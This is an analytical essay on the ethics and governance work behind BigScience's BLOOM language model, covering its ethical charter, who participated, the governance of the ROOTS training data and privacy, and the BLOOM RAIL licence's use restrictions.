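# Ethics, Governance and Social Impact in the BLOOM Technical Report (2022)

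## The BigScience project, its ethical charter and the case for open development

BLOOM is a large language model, a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word or word fragment, and can therefore write, translate and answer questions. It has 176 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and its training text covered 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages. BigScience, an open collaboration of researchers, released it in July 2022. Newer models became more capable long ago, but BLOOM still matters to people who study AI governance because its makers worked on ethical and legal questions while building it and published an account of how they did it.

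The project grew out of talks in late 2020 and early 2021 between Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, Stéphane Requena of GENCI and Pierre-François Lavallée of IDRIS. Hugging Face is an American company that runs a leading platform for sharing AI models and datasets. GENCI, a French public computing body, designed and built the Jean Zay supercomputer, and IDRIS operates it for France's national research organisation. Akiki, Pistilli and five other participants write in their case study *BigScience* (2022) that the talks began with what AI researchers could do on the machine, which had close to 2,700 GPUs, the processors that train large models. The talks soon turned to training a language model on the order of 100 billion parameters. Private companies were training most such models, with no oversight from other researchers or from the people the models might harm.

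GENCI granted the project computing time on Jean Zay. The grant request already listed openness, inclusion and responsibility as the project's driving values. Training the final model took about three and a half months on 384 GPUs.

The main account of the work is the project's technical report, *BLOOM*, by Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, which BigScience first posted in November 2022. Most of it concerns engineering and test scores, and it has no ethics chapter. Section 2.1 gives the argument for building the model in the open, and section 2.2 describes BigScience and its ethical charter. Section 3.1 covers data governance, section 3.5.1 covers carbon emissions, and section 3.6 covers the licence and model card (a document on the model's intended uses and limits). Sections 4.6 and 4.10 report results on fairness, toxicity and bias. Section numbers follow the June 2023 revision, which cites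 works from 2023 and so differs in places from the first posting.

### The argument in section 2.1

The case for open development starts with the cost of larger models, which perform better but are too expensive for most researchers to help develop, evaluate or use routinely. One result, according to Le Scao and colleagues, is that most large models are trained mainly on English text. The computing also produces greenhouse gases, and climate change does most harm to communities already marginalised.

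Only a handful of institutions can afford to develop large language models, and most are companies whose expertise is mainly technical. The authors argue that this makes inclusive and reliable governance of the technology less likely, for two reasons. First, companies shape what the public expects of language models, and inflated expectations then distort research and policy, with consequences that could be dire in areas such as medicine. Second, developers make design choices that affect people's lives much as regulations do, an idea the authors take from the political theorist Langdon Winner. Yet developers don't have to consult the people affected, as lawmakers usually do.

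The BLOOM Technical Report concludes that when developers put their own definitions of performance ahead of a model's effect on society, their values prevail over those of its users, including people the model affects indirectly. It adds that before BigScience, the research collective EleutherAI was the only non-corporate group outside China developing large language models.

This reasoning supports wider participation more directly than it supports releasing the weights, the learned numbers needed to run or alter a model. If design choices work like regulation, developers should consult people before making them. By the time developers publish the weights, they have already chosen the languages, texts and filters. BigScience could have consulted widely and kept the weights private, and a company can publish weights without consulting widely. Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025), in *A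 Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, report from earlier research that the developers of most open language models involve few outsiders until the model is released.

Release does help with the other complaints. Researchers who hold the weights can test a model, which gives them some defence against inflated claims. They can also adapt it without paying to train a new one. However, cost still limits who can do this. When BigScience ran BLOOM as a live service, it used a cloud machine with 16 GPUs. A university department without such equipment may have no practical way to use the full model, even though it has permission. Release also lets people use the model in ways that the participants would have refused, so BigScience attached a licence with 13 use restrictions.

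Another difficulty is that the authors' complaint concerns users and other affected people, whereas BigScience mostly recruited researchers. Having more developers from more places brings more values into the design, which is a real gain. But a researcher who speaks Swahili has no mandate from other Swahili speakers, and the kind of consultation the regulation analogy requires would have to reach them too.

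Le Scao and colleagues' concern about carbon seems to count against their decision to train another very large model, which by their own estimate caused about 81 tonnes of emissions. The best reply is that a shared model can spare other groups from training their own. That may well be true, but it depends on how many training runs BLOOM replaced, which they do not estimate. Their comparison of BLOOM's emissions with those of similar models helps to show that they trained it relatively cleanly, but not that another model of that size was needed.

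Akiki and colleagues acknowledge that a much smaller team than BigScience's could have trained a multilingual model, using some of the modelling groups, the engineering group and an existing collection of web text. They argue that this smaller effort would not have met the project's goals of responsibility and inclusivity. The case for BigScience's method therefore rests on its values, which the participants set down in the ethical charter.

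### The ethical charter

BigScience wrote the charter to state values that contributors could commit to, to guide later documents on specific issues, and to promote those values among other researchers. The later documents included the licence and the model card. The charter distinguishes intrinsic values, which are ends in themselves, from extrinsic values, which are means to other ends. BigScience regarded extrinsic values as replaceable, so that the community could change its methods over time while keeping its aims.

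| Intrinsic value | What it means in the charter | Extrinsic value that serves it |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusivity | Equal access without discrimination, and a sense of belonging | Interdisciplinarity |
| Diversity | Contributors from many countries, fields and kinds of institution | Multilingualism |
| Reproducibility | Experiments and conclusions that other researchers can repeat | Transparency |
| Openness | A process that researchers anywhere can join, and open release that takes account of risk | Accessibility to the wider public |
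| Responsibility | Individual and collective responsibility for social and environmental effects | None |

Responsibility is the only one of the five intrinsic values without a matching extrinsic value. The charter instead mentions practical tools for it, including software to monitor and lower energy use and carbon emissions, and a legal playbook for language researchers. The playbook came out of a week-long event with New York University's law faculty in January 2022, where about 30 legal scholars answered questions about privacy, copyright and licensing in nine jurisdictions, including Brazil, China and South Africa.

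The drafters needed an ethical approach that people from many cultures and disciplines could share. They began from value pluralism, the view that there are several basic values and that people may reasonably rank them differently. To accommodate those differences, they drew on the Confucian idea of harmony, in which different parties keep their differences and look for a balance between them. Jernite, Pistilli and Muñoz Ferrandis (2022), in *Social Context of LLMs*, explain that they had considered virtue ethics, utilitarianism and deontology (the ethics of duty), but found these Western traditions ill-suited because, in their view, each works towards a single definition of value. That description is rather sweeping. Some deontologists also accept several basic duties that can conflict, so the drafters could probably have found a pluralist theory within the Western tradition. Still, the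 choice suited a project that wanted to avoid imposing one philosophical tradition on everyone.

In practice, the participants could use harmony to conduct a disagreement, but not to resolve it. Openness and responsibility can conflict when a model has harmful uses, and the charter does not rank them, so the project's hardest ethical decision, how to weigh one against the other, had to be made outside the charter. BigScience promised open release "taking into account the risks derived from the use of the model", but acknowledged that nobody could predict every use and referred readers to the licence and the model card.

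For decisions between working groups, the participants aimed for consensus, which meant talking until they had dealt with all major objections. They did not require unanimity. Jernite and colleagues report that in a few cases the participants asked one of the core organisers to decide. The charter also gives any member who does not feel aligned with one of its values the right to object "at appropriate times and places", but it names no body to hear the objection and sets no deadline for a reply. Members are accountable for compliance individually and as a group, but the charter provides no penalty for a breach. It is best read as a statement of shared commitments that people could invoke in an argument.

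Drafting the charter took months. Participants first proposed values in a shared document, then met every two weeks and continued the discussion in writing between meetings. Akiki and colleagues recall that people felt strongly about how the values were defined, and that it took considerable effort to get most collaborators involved. More people joined in once they had a first draft to react to. Specialists in applied ethics and law made the final revision, and the community adopted the latest version through a questionnaire.

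The organisers chose a questionnaire to reach people who had no time for ethical debate, accepting that it left less room to discuss individual points. Akiki and colleagues do not give the number of replies or the share who agreed. Without those figures, it is hard to tell how far the charter expressed the views of the whole membership rather than those of the people who came to the meetings.

### Who took part

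More than 1,200 people registered with BigScience and gained access to its communication channels. Akiki and colleagues could trace a direct contribution to the released products for 365 of them, or roughly 30 per cent. They mapped where 308 contributors lived and counted 38 countries, with the largest group in the United States. The charter gives a total of over 900 researchers from 50 countries, while Linåker and colleagues give more than 1,000 contributors from 66 nations and 250 organisations. The totals probably differ because they date from different times and define participation differently. The 365 traced contributors are the best available measure of who did the work, though the count may miss people who contributed only to discussions.

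Akiki and colleagues list the countries where participants lived, but the list contains only 29 places and omits the United States. It includes three African countries, Kenya, Nigeria and Ghana, although BLOOM's training text includes more than 20 African languages. Because the list is based on residence, it would not identify any African researchers who lived in Europe or North America. Even so, a language's presence in the training text is weak evidence that many of its speakers helped build the model.

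The organisers were aware of this risk and wanted to avoid what scholars call helicopter research, in which a well-funded institution collects what it needs from a community and leaves. While the project's goals were still open, they contacted grassroots groups, national libraries, advocacy organisations and universities outside their own networks. They wanted diversity among the leaders as well as the members, so they asked participants what would make it easier to chair working groups. They also supported work of no direct use to BLOOM, and groups on biomedical data and historical texts later became separate projects.

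BigScience started with 10 proposed working groups and ended with 30, covering subjects from data and engineering to evaluation and law. Participants could join several groups and start new ones. Most written discussion took place on Slack and in shared documents so that people in different time zones could follow it. Live meetings were better for discussing subtle points, but no hour suited participants on every continent.

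The organisers surveyed participants at the end of the project, and 24 people answered, at most 2 per cent of those who registered. The respondents rated the project very highly. Almost 70 per cent said they would join a follow-up, and nobody ruled it out. These results deserve little weight, because so few people answered and those who did are likely to have stayed to the end and had a good experience.

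Their complaints are more informative, since the respondents were well disposed to the project. They rated communication between working groups much lower than communication within them. Latecomers had trouble navigating the many channels, and some respondents criticised the dominance of English. When asked what the project should do differently, most wanted more steering, more funding or the chance to join earlier. Most respondents had a background in computer science and mostly worked with other computer scientists, though some had additional training in fields such as linguistics, anthropology or law. If the wider membership was similar, BigScience drew people from more countries than a typical company laboratory does, but from a fairly narrow set of professions.

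### Reliance on Hugging Face

BigScience never became a legal entity. The participants discussed setting one up several times but decided it would take too long. The informal arrangement also often let people who worked in industry join without asking their employers for formal approval. But BigScience could not pay contributors or raise money for expenses such as data licences, and companies with cautious legal departments found it harder to take part. Most survey respondents had worked as volunteers.

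Hugging Face filled much of the gap. The project's discussions ran on the company's Slack account, which outside participants joined as guests. Two of its employees managed the programme, one full-time and one part-time. When seeking consensus conflicted with a deadline, the company often resolved the conflict by committing its own resources. Akiki and colleagues write that it is "far from certain" that the project would have achieved what it did without those resources. Three of the paper's seven authors worked at Hugging Face, as did all three people who wrote the account of the charter's drafting. They knew the project from the inside and were candid about its dependence on the company, but they were also judging their own work.

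The admission matters for the argument in section 2.1 against leaving the technology to a few companies. BigScience had a public supercomputer and hundreds of contributors, and it still needed a private company to keep it running. The participants set the agenda of the working groups and wrote the charter together, so it was not a corporate project in disguise. But they could do so only with the company's support, and no written constitution protected them if the company lost interest.

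Some researchers doubt that participation can work at this scale. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) argues that when developers build a model for many different settings, any group that wants to influence it must compete with a vast number of others for a single firm's attention. The paper proposes a "subfloor", a layer between the general model and its final applications, where people in one field, such as journalism or financial services, share technical tools, norms and governance. Participants can then discuss a limited range of harms and have a better chance of changing something.

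This criticism applies only partly to BigScience, because its contributors helped build the model and did not have to petition a company from outside. It applies more strongly to everyone else BLOOM might affect, since a few hundred contributors could hardly anticipate people's concerns in every setting where the model might be used. The working groups on biomedical data and historical texts came closest to the proposed remedy, because each dealt with the particular needs of one field.

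Linåker and colleagues judge the project more favourably. They interviewed 17 developers from 14 open language model projects and concluded that openness has several dimensions. It depends on how people organise work on the data, software, computing and evaluation as well as on the model itself, and on the stage at which outsiders can join. Participation was usually selective in the early stages and became broader after release. They class BigScience with EleutherAI and a newer project, Marin, as pioneers of community-led development from the start. One of the four authors works at Hugging Face, and their description of BigScience as "values-driven" follows the project's own. Their comparison still supports the narrower claim that BigScience opened up a stage of development that most projects keep closed.

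BigScience has continued to rely on Hugging Face since the workshop closed in May 2022, because the company's platform hosts BLOOM, the public parts of its training data and the charter. In August 2026, Nolan's *Nvidia agrees to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, reports* (2026) relayed the news of a sale to Nvidia, which made the GPUs on which BLOOM trained. Nvidia confirmed the agreement on 3 September and expects to complete it in the first half of 2027, if regulators approve. According to Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that Hugging Face would remain an open platform and that developers would not have to use Nvidia's technology. Axios leaves open whether Nvidia will still steer them towards its products. People who have already downloaded BLOOM can keep running it whatever the new owner decides.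 BigScience has no legal standing to negotiate with Nvidia over the files on the platform and no budget to host them elsewhere.

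## How the training data was governed

BigScience trained BLOOM on ROOTS, a 1.61-terabyte text corpus that its participants assembled from 498 datasets. Section 3.1 of the technical report describes this work and first criticizes the usual method. Developers of large models generally take text from a web crawl, an automated copy of a vast number of web pages, and use simple rules to pick out the "high-quality" part. Le Scao and colleagues object that quality here commonly means whatever raises a model's test scores. Developers who work this way get the most text for the least money and give little thought to the data subjects, the people who wrote the text or appear in it.

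The BLOOM Technical Report gives examples of the harm bulk filtering can do. In one corpus, a list of banned words meant to block pornography also removed LGBTQ+ text and text in African American English. In another project, developers used links from Reddit to choose which pages to include, and their models then favoured American views. *The ROOTS Search Tool* (Piktus, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) notes that 67 per cent of Reddit's American users are men and 64 per cent are aged 18 to 29, so the filter favoured the interests of a narrow group. Bulk filtering also tends to lose the record of who wrote each text, which makes a corpus hard to govern later.

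BigScience's data governance group designed a permanent international structure for sharing language data and advised on the data that BLOOM needed straight away.

### The plan for a network of custodians

BigScience's early project page *Data Governance* proposed a small network of "data custodians". Some, perhaps the Internet Archive or a national library, would provide text, and others would host it for at least a year. BigScience was looking for partners in the United States, Japan, Kenya, France and Vietnam. It had not yet worked out how to control access to the data or how people could ask to have their own data removed.

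Jernite, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology*, turned this idea into a full design with six roles. An organisation could hold more than one role.

| Role | Who might hold it | What they may decide |
|---|---|---|
| Data rights-holders | Writers, social media users, newspapers and others with legal rights in a text, including privacy rights | Whether to share their data, and whether to ask for its removal |
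| Data providers | Publishers, archives and research groups that supply data | What others may use the data for, as far as the rights-holders allow |
| Data hosts | Institutions that store data from their own region | Which data to accept, who gets access, and any further restrictions |
| Data modelers | Researchers and developers who train models | What data they need and in what form |
| Data Stewardship Organization | Representatives of all the other roles | Standard licences and shared tools, but not the terms that others agree between themselves |
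| Data helpers | Lawyers, legal scholars and advocacy groups | Nothing directly; they advise on rights, regulations and effects on the public |

A provider would set conditions in a contract with a host, and the host would pass them on, with any of its own, in a contract with each modeler. Modelers would also agree not to redistribute the data. If a person found their private information in a dataset and made a valid request, the host would have to delete it. The modeler might then have to download a new copy after a fixed period, so that the deleted text did not remain on other computers.

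The group did not aim for fully open data because nobody can recall the copies of a corpus once anyone can download it. In a June 2022 blog post, Jernite and colleagues added that a rule of using only freely shareable text would exclude communities that want to take part in research without giving up control of their data. Participants with ties to Africa and South-East Asia had warned that completely open data could lead to exploitation. The group wanted hosts to be close to the providers, preferably in the same jurisdiction, so that both would understand a removal request in the same way.

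Control over the data makes experiments harder to repeat, because researchers need the same data and each deletion changes it. The group hoped that standard descriptions of the data and supervised access would be enough. They would be enough for inspecting the corpus, but not for training on exactly the same text.

The paper includes a draft contract between data providers and hosts. A provider could forbid the host to publish the data, or allow access only to people who signed a non-dissemination agreement. It could also require developers to release the resulting models openly. Either party could end the contract with 60 days' notice, and both would then have to stop using the data within 14 days and delete it. Termination would not affect completed "derived work", a term that covers anything made with the data, so a provider that withdrew its data could keep it out of future models but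 could not require anyone to withdraw or retrain an existing one.

The draft contract, version 0.1, needed more work. It calls the host's licence irrevocable and perpetual, yet lets either party terminate it. Disputes go first to a process run by the BigScience community, which was not a legal entity. The group's list of values includes a right to share in the financial and social benefits of one's data, but the contract rules out fees and royalties. Jernite and colleagues suggest that a host could give providers any analyses or cleaned-up versions of their data, which might be useful to a small archive but would not give it a share of the money.

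A more basic problem is that contracts between institutions cannot secure the consent of most people who write on the web. BigScience named Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages, as one of its examples of a provider, but Common Crawl does not own the pages it copies. The people who wrote those pages would have only the right to object afterwards, which they could use only if they found out that their text was in the corpus.

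### What BigScience did instead

BigScience did not have time to fully establish the international organisation before training began. Le Scao and colleagues describe three ways the plan still shaped ROOTS.

First, participants sought permission from specific providers where they could. The technical report names the French newspaper *Le Monde* and the Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute that manages S2ORC, a large collection of academic papers. *Le Monde*'s permission is stronger because the newspaper publishes its own articles, whereas the Allen Institute manages papers that other people wrote.

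Participants also kept the sources separate until the last stages of processing, so they could trace each text and treat each source according to its own terms. This worked only in part. Piktus and colleagues later tried to link passages in ROOTS to the original pages, but found web addresses only for the datasets that participants had taken from selected websites.

BigScience offered direct access to 223 of the corpus's 498 datasets, or 45 per cent, after considering their licences, privacy risks and agreements with custodians. The datasets vary greatly in size, so this figure does not show what share of the text is directly available. Researchers who need the whole corpus can apply through a sign-up form. According to *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023), users must commit to the ethical charter even to access the released part. Limiting access in this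 way is the clearest case of BigScience putting its principles into practice, since publishing everything would have been easier and would have pleased researchers who value reproducibility.

The project also changed how people chose the text. Participants held hackathons with groups such as Machine Learning Tokyo, LatinX in AI and Masakhane, which works on African languages. They listed 252 sources, with at least 21 for each language category, and proposed another 456 websites to widen the geographical range. Together, these hand-picked sources made up 62 per cent of ROOTS.

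For the remaining web text, fluent speakers set the filters for each language. To address the banned-word problem, their instructions allowed them to list only words that people use systematically in a pornographic context, and excluded insults, medical terms and every word referring to race or sexual orientation. This restriction was sensible and probably spared a good deal of legitimate text. The filter removed about 1 per cent of documents in each language. Laurençon and colleagues give these rates by language, so they cannot show whether a particular dialect or community lost more than others.

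BigScience had meant to handle each source according to its licence, but a bug limited the code it took from GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to files under GPL licences. These licences let people reuse code on condition that they share modified versions under the same terms.

### Which languages got in

BigScience started with eight of the world's most widely spoken languages. On the advice of language communities, it added other Niger-Congo languages, spoken across much of sub-Saharan Africa, alongside Swahili, and other Indic languages alongside Hindi and Urdu. Any group of three or more participants fluent in another language could then add it if they agreed to choose the sources and guide the processing. This requirement was meant to avoid a problem found in earlier research, which showed that when developers rely on software to sort web text by language, the results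 can be very different from what they intended.

The rule gave speakers authority, but it also made the list of languages depend on who volunteered. ROOTS includes Basque and Fon, a language of Benin, but not German, Japanese or Russian. Le Scao and colleagues list the amount of text in each language, which varies enormously.

| Part of ROOTS | Size in gigabytes | Share of the corpus |
|---|---|---|
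| English | 485.0 | 30.0% |
| Simplified Chinese | 261.0 | 16.2% |
| French | 208.2 | 12.9% |
| Spanish | 175.1 | 10.8% |
| Programming languages | 174.7 | 10.8% |
| Hindi | 24.6 | 1.5% |
| All 21 Niger-Congo languages | 0.43 | 0.03% |

English makes up 30 per cent of ROOTS, a much smaller share than in the training data of the mostly English models that the paper criticises. But ROOTS still has about 1,100 times as much English as text in all the Niger-Congo languages combined. Swahili makes up more than half of the Niger-Congo text, while Chitumbuka, a language of Malawi and Zambia, has 170 kilobytes, roughly the length of a short book.

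BigScience's quality controls contributed to this gap. It used general web-crawl text only in the 13 languages for which native speakers had set the filters. None was a Niger-Congo language, so the crawl added a lot of English and Spanish but no Swahili or Yoruba. Using unchecked text would have raised the totals for African languages, but perhaps with spam or pages in the wrong language. BigScience's choice was defensible, but "46 languages" is a poor guide to how well the corpus represents their speakers. Laurençon and colleagues acknowledge that even within a language, relying on digitised sources favours privileged voices and varieties.

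### Web text and personal information

The other 38 per cent of ROOTS, around 610 gigabytes, came from OSCAR, a collection drawn from Common Crawl's February 2021 copy of the web. Laurençon and colleagues say participants included it to make their model easier to compare with other large models, which relied on similar text, and because they were about a third short of the data they needed to make the best use of their computing time.

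Both reasons are about performance and comparison with other models, and section 2.1 of the technical report criticises developers for putting these first. Laurençon and colleagues accept that using the crawl conflicted with the project's values of consent and privacy, and say it is "next to impossible" to identify the individual authors and ask their permission. The compromise is understandable for a project with a fixed supercomputer allocation, but it means BigScience set consent aside for more than a third of the corpus.

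The true share is probably higher, because some of the hand-picked sources were also web crawls. Participants extracted text from 539 selected websites through Common Crawl's archives, although they later dropped some of these sites. Much of the Chinese text came from WuDao, another web-based corpus, and Laurençon and colleagues have similar concerns about it. A participant who recommends a website has considered its quality, but this doesn't mean that the people who wrote it have consented to its use.

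To protect privacy, BigScience used regular expressions, which are rules that match text of a set form. It searched for email addresses, social media handles, IP addresses, and identifiers such as phone and credit card numbers, and replaced each match with a marker. Working groups had lively disagreements about which categories to include, because removing too many numbers could stop the model from learning how people write dates and quantities. These rules cannot recognise a person's name or a paragraph about someone's illness.

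The participants had hoped to handle personal information better. In a two-month hackathon, 55 people created or labelled examples of it in nine languages, including Yoruba and Farsi. Others built a tool that used language models to find names and other personal details in more than 100 languages. BigScience did not use the tool on ROOTS because the corpus was very large, the deadline was close and nobody could fully assess how the changes would affect the model.

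BigScience applied the simpler redaction rules only to OSCAR, which it judged the riskiest source. The hand-picked sources, including forums and the selected websites, went into training without this redaction. Participants removed duplicates from OSCAR, which also helps privacy because models are more likely to memorise text that is repeated in their training data.

### Searching the corpus

Piktus and colleagues built a search engine that lets anyone look through all of ROOTS, including the datasets that BigScience did not release. It shows passages of up to 128 words, too short for users to reconstruct the corpus, and hides personal details detected by an improved set of rules. It must hide these because the stored dataset still contains the unredacted text. Seven of the paper's eight authors had also worked on ROOTS, so the paper is not an outside audit, but outsiders can use the tool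 to conduct one.

People who searched ROOTS, BLOOM's training data, soon found text in Danish and Ukrainian, neither of which is on the official list of languages, and at least five passages falsely arguing that Barack Obama was born in Kenya. They also found material from XNLI, a test of language understanding, so BLOOM's score on that test would not be a fair measure of its ability. When developers keep their training data secret, outsiders cannot search it for such problems.

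The tool is less useful to someone who finds their own writing or phone number. They can flag the passage and explain their objection, but Piktus and colleagues say these reports are mainly for future research on governance. In June 2022 the participants were still building the organisation that would manage the corpus after the project. In February 2023 Piktus and colleagues described the framework as partly implemented and wrote that the governance structure had operated only during the workshop. They suggest that any later project using the same hosts and agreements could act on the flagged passages. Until then, people can find their data in ROOTS and ask for its removal, but no permanent body is responsible for upholding the right to removal, which was central to the 2022 design.

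Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), at the University of Southern California, used ROOTS to study how a rights-holder could prove that a developer had used their work without permission. EU law lets rights-holders opt out of data mining by anyone other than academic researchers, but an opt-out is hard to enforce if developers do not disclose their data. *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* proposes that a publisher add the same secret random string to many of its documents before putting them online. The publisher can later measure how well a model predicts that string compared with other random strings. If the model does much better on the secret one, it almost certainly trained on the documents.

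To test whether this worked on a very large model, they looked for strings already in BLOOM's training data. They chose hashes, the random-looking codes that software computes from files, in text from the Stack Exchange forums, and counted how often each one occurred with the ROOTS search tool. They could reliably detect hashes that occurred at least about 90 times, with a false alarm rate below 5 per cent. Length also mattered, as one 128-character hash stood out very strongly after only 12 occurrences, whereas 32-character hashes gave strong results only after more than 100.

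Wei and colleagues conclude that the method could suit rights-holders with fairly small collections. It cannot help anyone whose work is already online without a watermark, and a developer who notices the watermark can delete it. The method also requires access to the probabilities that a model assigns to text. Anyone with BLOOM's weights can calculate these, but a company may withhold them for its own models.

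The experiment is also relevant to BigScience's decision to redact only OSCAR. BigScience removed hashes, among other identifiers, from OSCAR but left hashes in the Stack Exchange text, and BLOOM memorised some of them. Wei and colleagues did not test whether BLOOM had memorised personal details, but their result suggests that it could have memorised a phone number or email address that appeared often enough in the unredacted sources.

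## The licence and its use restrictions

BigScience limited access to much of ROOTS but let anyone download BLOOM, so it could not supervise how people used the model. It relied instead on a licence that permits free use except for 13 listed purposes.

The participants first considered a non-commercial licence. Jernite and colleagues explain that they dropped the idea because they could not define commercial use, and that whether a use was commercial often affected the risk of harm less than its other features did. For example, a university's free tool for judging asylum claims could do more harm than a spelling checker sold by a company.

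BigScience turned to behavioural-use licensing, in which a developer shares software or a model on condition that users avoid certain uses. In *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020), Contractor, McDuff and colleagues had argued that ethical guidelines are hard to enforce and legislation lags behind technology, whereas developers can attach conditions to their work immediately. These conditions can reflect technical limits as well as moral concerns. In one of their examples, the developer of a weather model trained only on data from the north-eastern United States could forbid its use for forecasts elsewhere.

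### What the licence grants and requires

BigScience (2022) dated version 1.0 of the licence 19 May and wrote it as an agreement between "You" and "the participants of BigScience". Users receive a free, worldwide and permanent copyright licence to copy, modify and distribute the model, and a similar licence for any patents that contributors hold in it. A user who sues someone claiming that BLOOM infringes a patent loses the patent licence. The licence permits commercial use but does not cover the training data.

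BigScience released the code it used to develop the model under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that does not limit use. Anyone can therefore use the training scripts to build a new model for a purpose that the BLOOM licence forbids, as long as they don't draw on BLOOM itself.

The restrictions cover BLOOM and its "derivatives", which include modified versions and any other model that a developer builds by transferring BLOOM's weights or output to it so that it performs similarly. The licence mentions distillation (training one model to imitate another) and training on synthetic text generated by BLOOM. A developer who uses BLOOM's answers to train a small chatbot to behave like BLOOM must therefore keep the restrictions, but one who uses them to train a detector of machine-written text probably need not, because the detector is not meant to perform like BLOOM.

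Clause 4a requires anyone who distributes BLOOM or a derivative to include the restrictions "as an enforceable provision" in their own agreement with users. Clause 5 adds that distributors must require those users to comply. The restrictions should therefore pass from one developer to the next, much as the terms of GPL licences do. Under clause 6, BigScience claims no rights in the text that users generate, and users are accountable for it.

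Under clause 7, BigScience may restrict use remotely when someone breaks the licence, and users should make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. Unlike a company that runs a model on its own servers, BigScience cannot cut off people who have downloaded BLOOM, so the clause has little practical force against them.

The licence also lacks a clause that ends a user's rights after a breach. Contractor and colleagues' sample licence includes a clause that lets the licensor terminate the agreement, demand that the user return or destroy every copy, and publicise the violation for a year. BLOOM's copyright grant is "irrevocable", but it begins "Subject to the terms and conditions of this License". BigScience could argue from those words that a user who breaks a restriction was never entitled to use the model in that way.

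### The 13 restrictions

Attachment A lists the forbidden uses, which fall into five broad kinds.

| Kind of use | Restrictions in Attachment A |
|---|---|
| Illegal use | (a) Breaking any applicable law or regulation |
| Harm to people | (b) Exploiting or harming minors; (d) generating or spreading personal information that can be used to harm someone; (f) defamation and harassment; (j) exploiting a group's vulnerabilities, such as age, to distort behaviour in a harmful way |
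| Deception | (c) Spreading verifiably false information in order to harm others; (e) generating or spreading content without disclosing that a machine wrote it; (g) impersonation |
| Unfair decisions | (h) Fully automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights or create binding obligations; (i) harm or discrimination based on social behaviour or personality; (k) discrimination based on legally protected characteristics |
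| Sensitive fields | (l) Medical advice and the interpretation of medical results; (m) generating or spreading information for use in justice, law enforcement, immigration or asylum processes |

Only some of the restrictions depend on the user's intent. Restriction (c) covers false information only if someone spreads it "with the purpose of harming others", so an honest mistake does not break it. Restriction (k) covers any use "which has the effect of discriminating", even if the user did not intend to discriminate. Restriction (l) forbids medical advice even when the advice is correct.

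Jernite and colleagues list several sources for the restrictions, including the model card, scientific evidence, the opinions of participants from different disciplines, and the draft of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. Restrictions (i) and (j) cover practices similar to those the draft proposed to ban. The final Act, adopted in 2024, bans social scoring and the harmful exploitation of vulnerable groups, so a person in the EU who breaks either restriction may now be breaking the law as well as the licence.

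### An example: a health chatbot

Suppose a company fine-tunes BLOOM (trains it further) on conversations between doctors and patients, then sells online access to the resulting chatbot.

The licence lets the company charge for the service. The chatbot is a derivative, and selling access to it counts as distribution even though customers never receive the weights. The company must therefore write the use restrictions into its terms of service, tell customers that the restrictions apply and require customers to comply. It must also give customers a copy of the licence, mark the files it has changed and keep the existing copyright notices. It is accountable for what it generates with the chatbot.

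Even if the company does all this, it breaks restriction (l) when the chatbot tells a patient which medicine to take or what a blood test means. A notice that a machine wrote the answer would satisfy restriction (e) but not (l), and having a doctor check every answer would not change this. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) compares seven licences of this type and summarises the medical restriction with exceptions for accredited systems, supervised research and oversight by a medical professional. BLOOM's licence contains none of these exceptions.

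The company could probably offer a chatbot that only booked appointments. It is less clear whether the chatbot could also give general health information, because the licence does not define medical advice.

A customer such as a clinic that offers the chatbot to its own patients must also pass the restrictions on to them, and a customer who publishes the chatbot's answers as their own writing breaks restriction (e). But a stranger who copies those answers from the customer's website has had no dealings with the company or BigScience and has not agreed to any terms.

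### How the licence fits with the charter and model card

*Stronger Together* (Pistilli, Jernite and colleagues, 2023) explains why to use a licence alongside the ethical charter and model card. A charter is hard to enforce on its own, so the licence turns the charter's values into duties. The model card gives the licence's drafters technical grounds for particular restrictions.

The ban on medical advice shows how the charter, model card and licence work together. The charter commits BigScience to responsibility for the social effects of its work. The model card warns that BLOOM produces "content that appears factual but may not be correct" and puts biomedical uses out of scope. The licence forbids medical advice, where a plausible error could injure someone. The documents can support permissions in the same way. The charter values reproducibility, so the licence lets researchers study and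 reuse the model, and the model card lists the hardware needed to repeat the training.

The card also puts finance out of scope and treats spam as misuse, but the licence does not specifically ban either. A bank that used BLOOM to summarise company reports would ignore the card's advice without necessarily breaking the licence. It makes sense to keep the card's list separate from the licence's, because an unreliable use is not always harmful enough to forbid. Still, a user who reads only one of the documents could easily misjudge what BigScience allows.

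All four of the paper's authors worked at Hugging Face, which funded the research, and some had helped design the licence. They explain clearly how the documents support one another but leave specific methods of enforcement outside the paper's scope. This is a significant gap because their case for adding a licence to the charter depends largely on the licence being enforceable.

### The dispute over open source

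The Open Source Definition, the standard that most software developers use, does not allow a licence to discriminate against any person, group or field of endeavour. Contractor and colleagues discuss an early example of a conflict with this rule, the licence for the JSON data format, which required people to use the software "for Good, not Evil". They accept that people understand this condition to violate the definition because it restricts use. BLOOM's ban on medical advice violates the definition for the same reason. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition, applied the principle to AI in October 2024, when it defined open-source AI as a system that people may use for any purpose without asking permission.

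ScanCode LicenseDB, an independent catalogue of software licences, classifies BLOOM's licence as "Proprietary Free" in its entry *BigScience RAIL License v1.0*, which separates it from open-source licences even though users pay nothing.

The licence's designers defend a different meaning of openness. In the RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, an August 2022 post about the licence's successor, they say that "open" refers to free access and flexible reuse and redistribution. Their entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, *BigScience BLOOM Responsible AI License (RAIL) 1.0*, adds that an open-source licence does not in itself make people use a model responsibly. That is true and supports having restrictions, but it does not justify calling the result open source. BigScience mostly avoided the confusion by describing BLOOM as "open-access".

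The restrictions also create practical problems. Contractor and colleagues point out that developers cannot add them to software under version 3 of the GPL, which forbids further limits on use. Company lawyers already know the common open-source licences, but they must check each set of restrictions before their developers can use a model.

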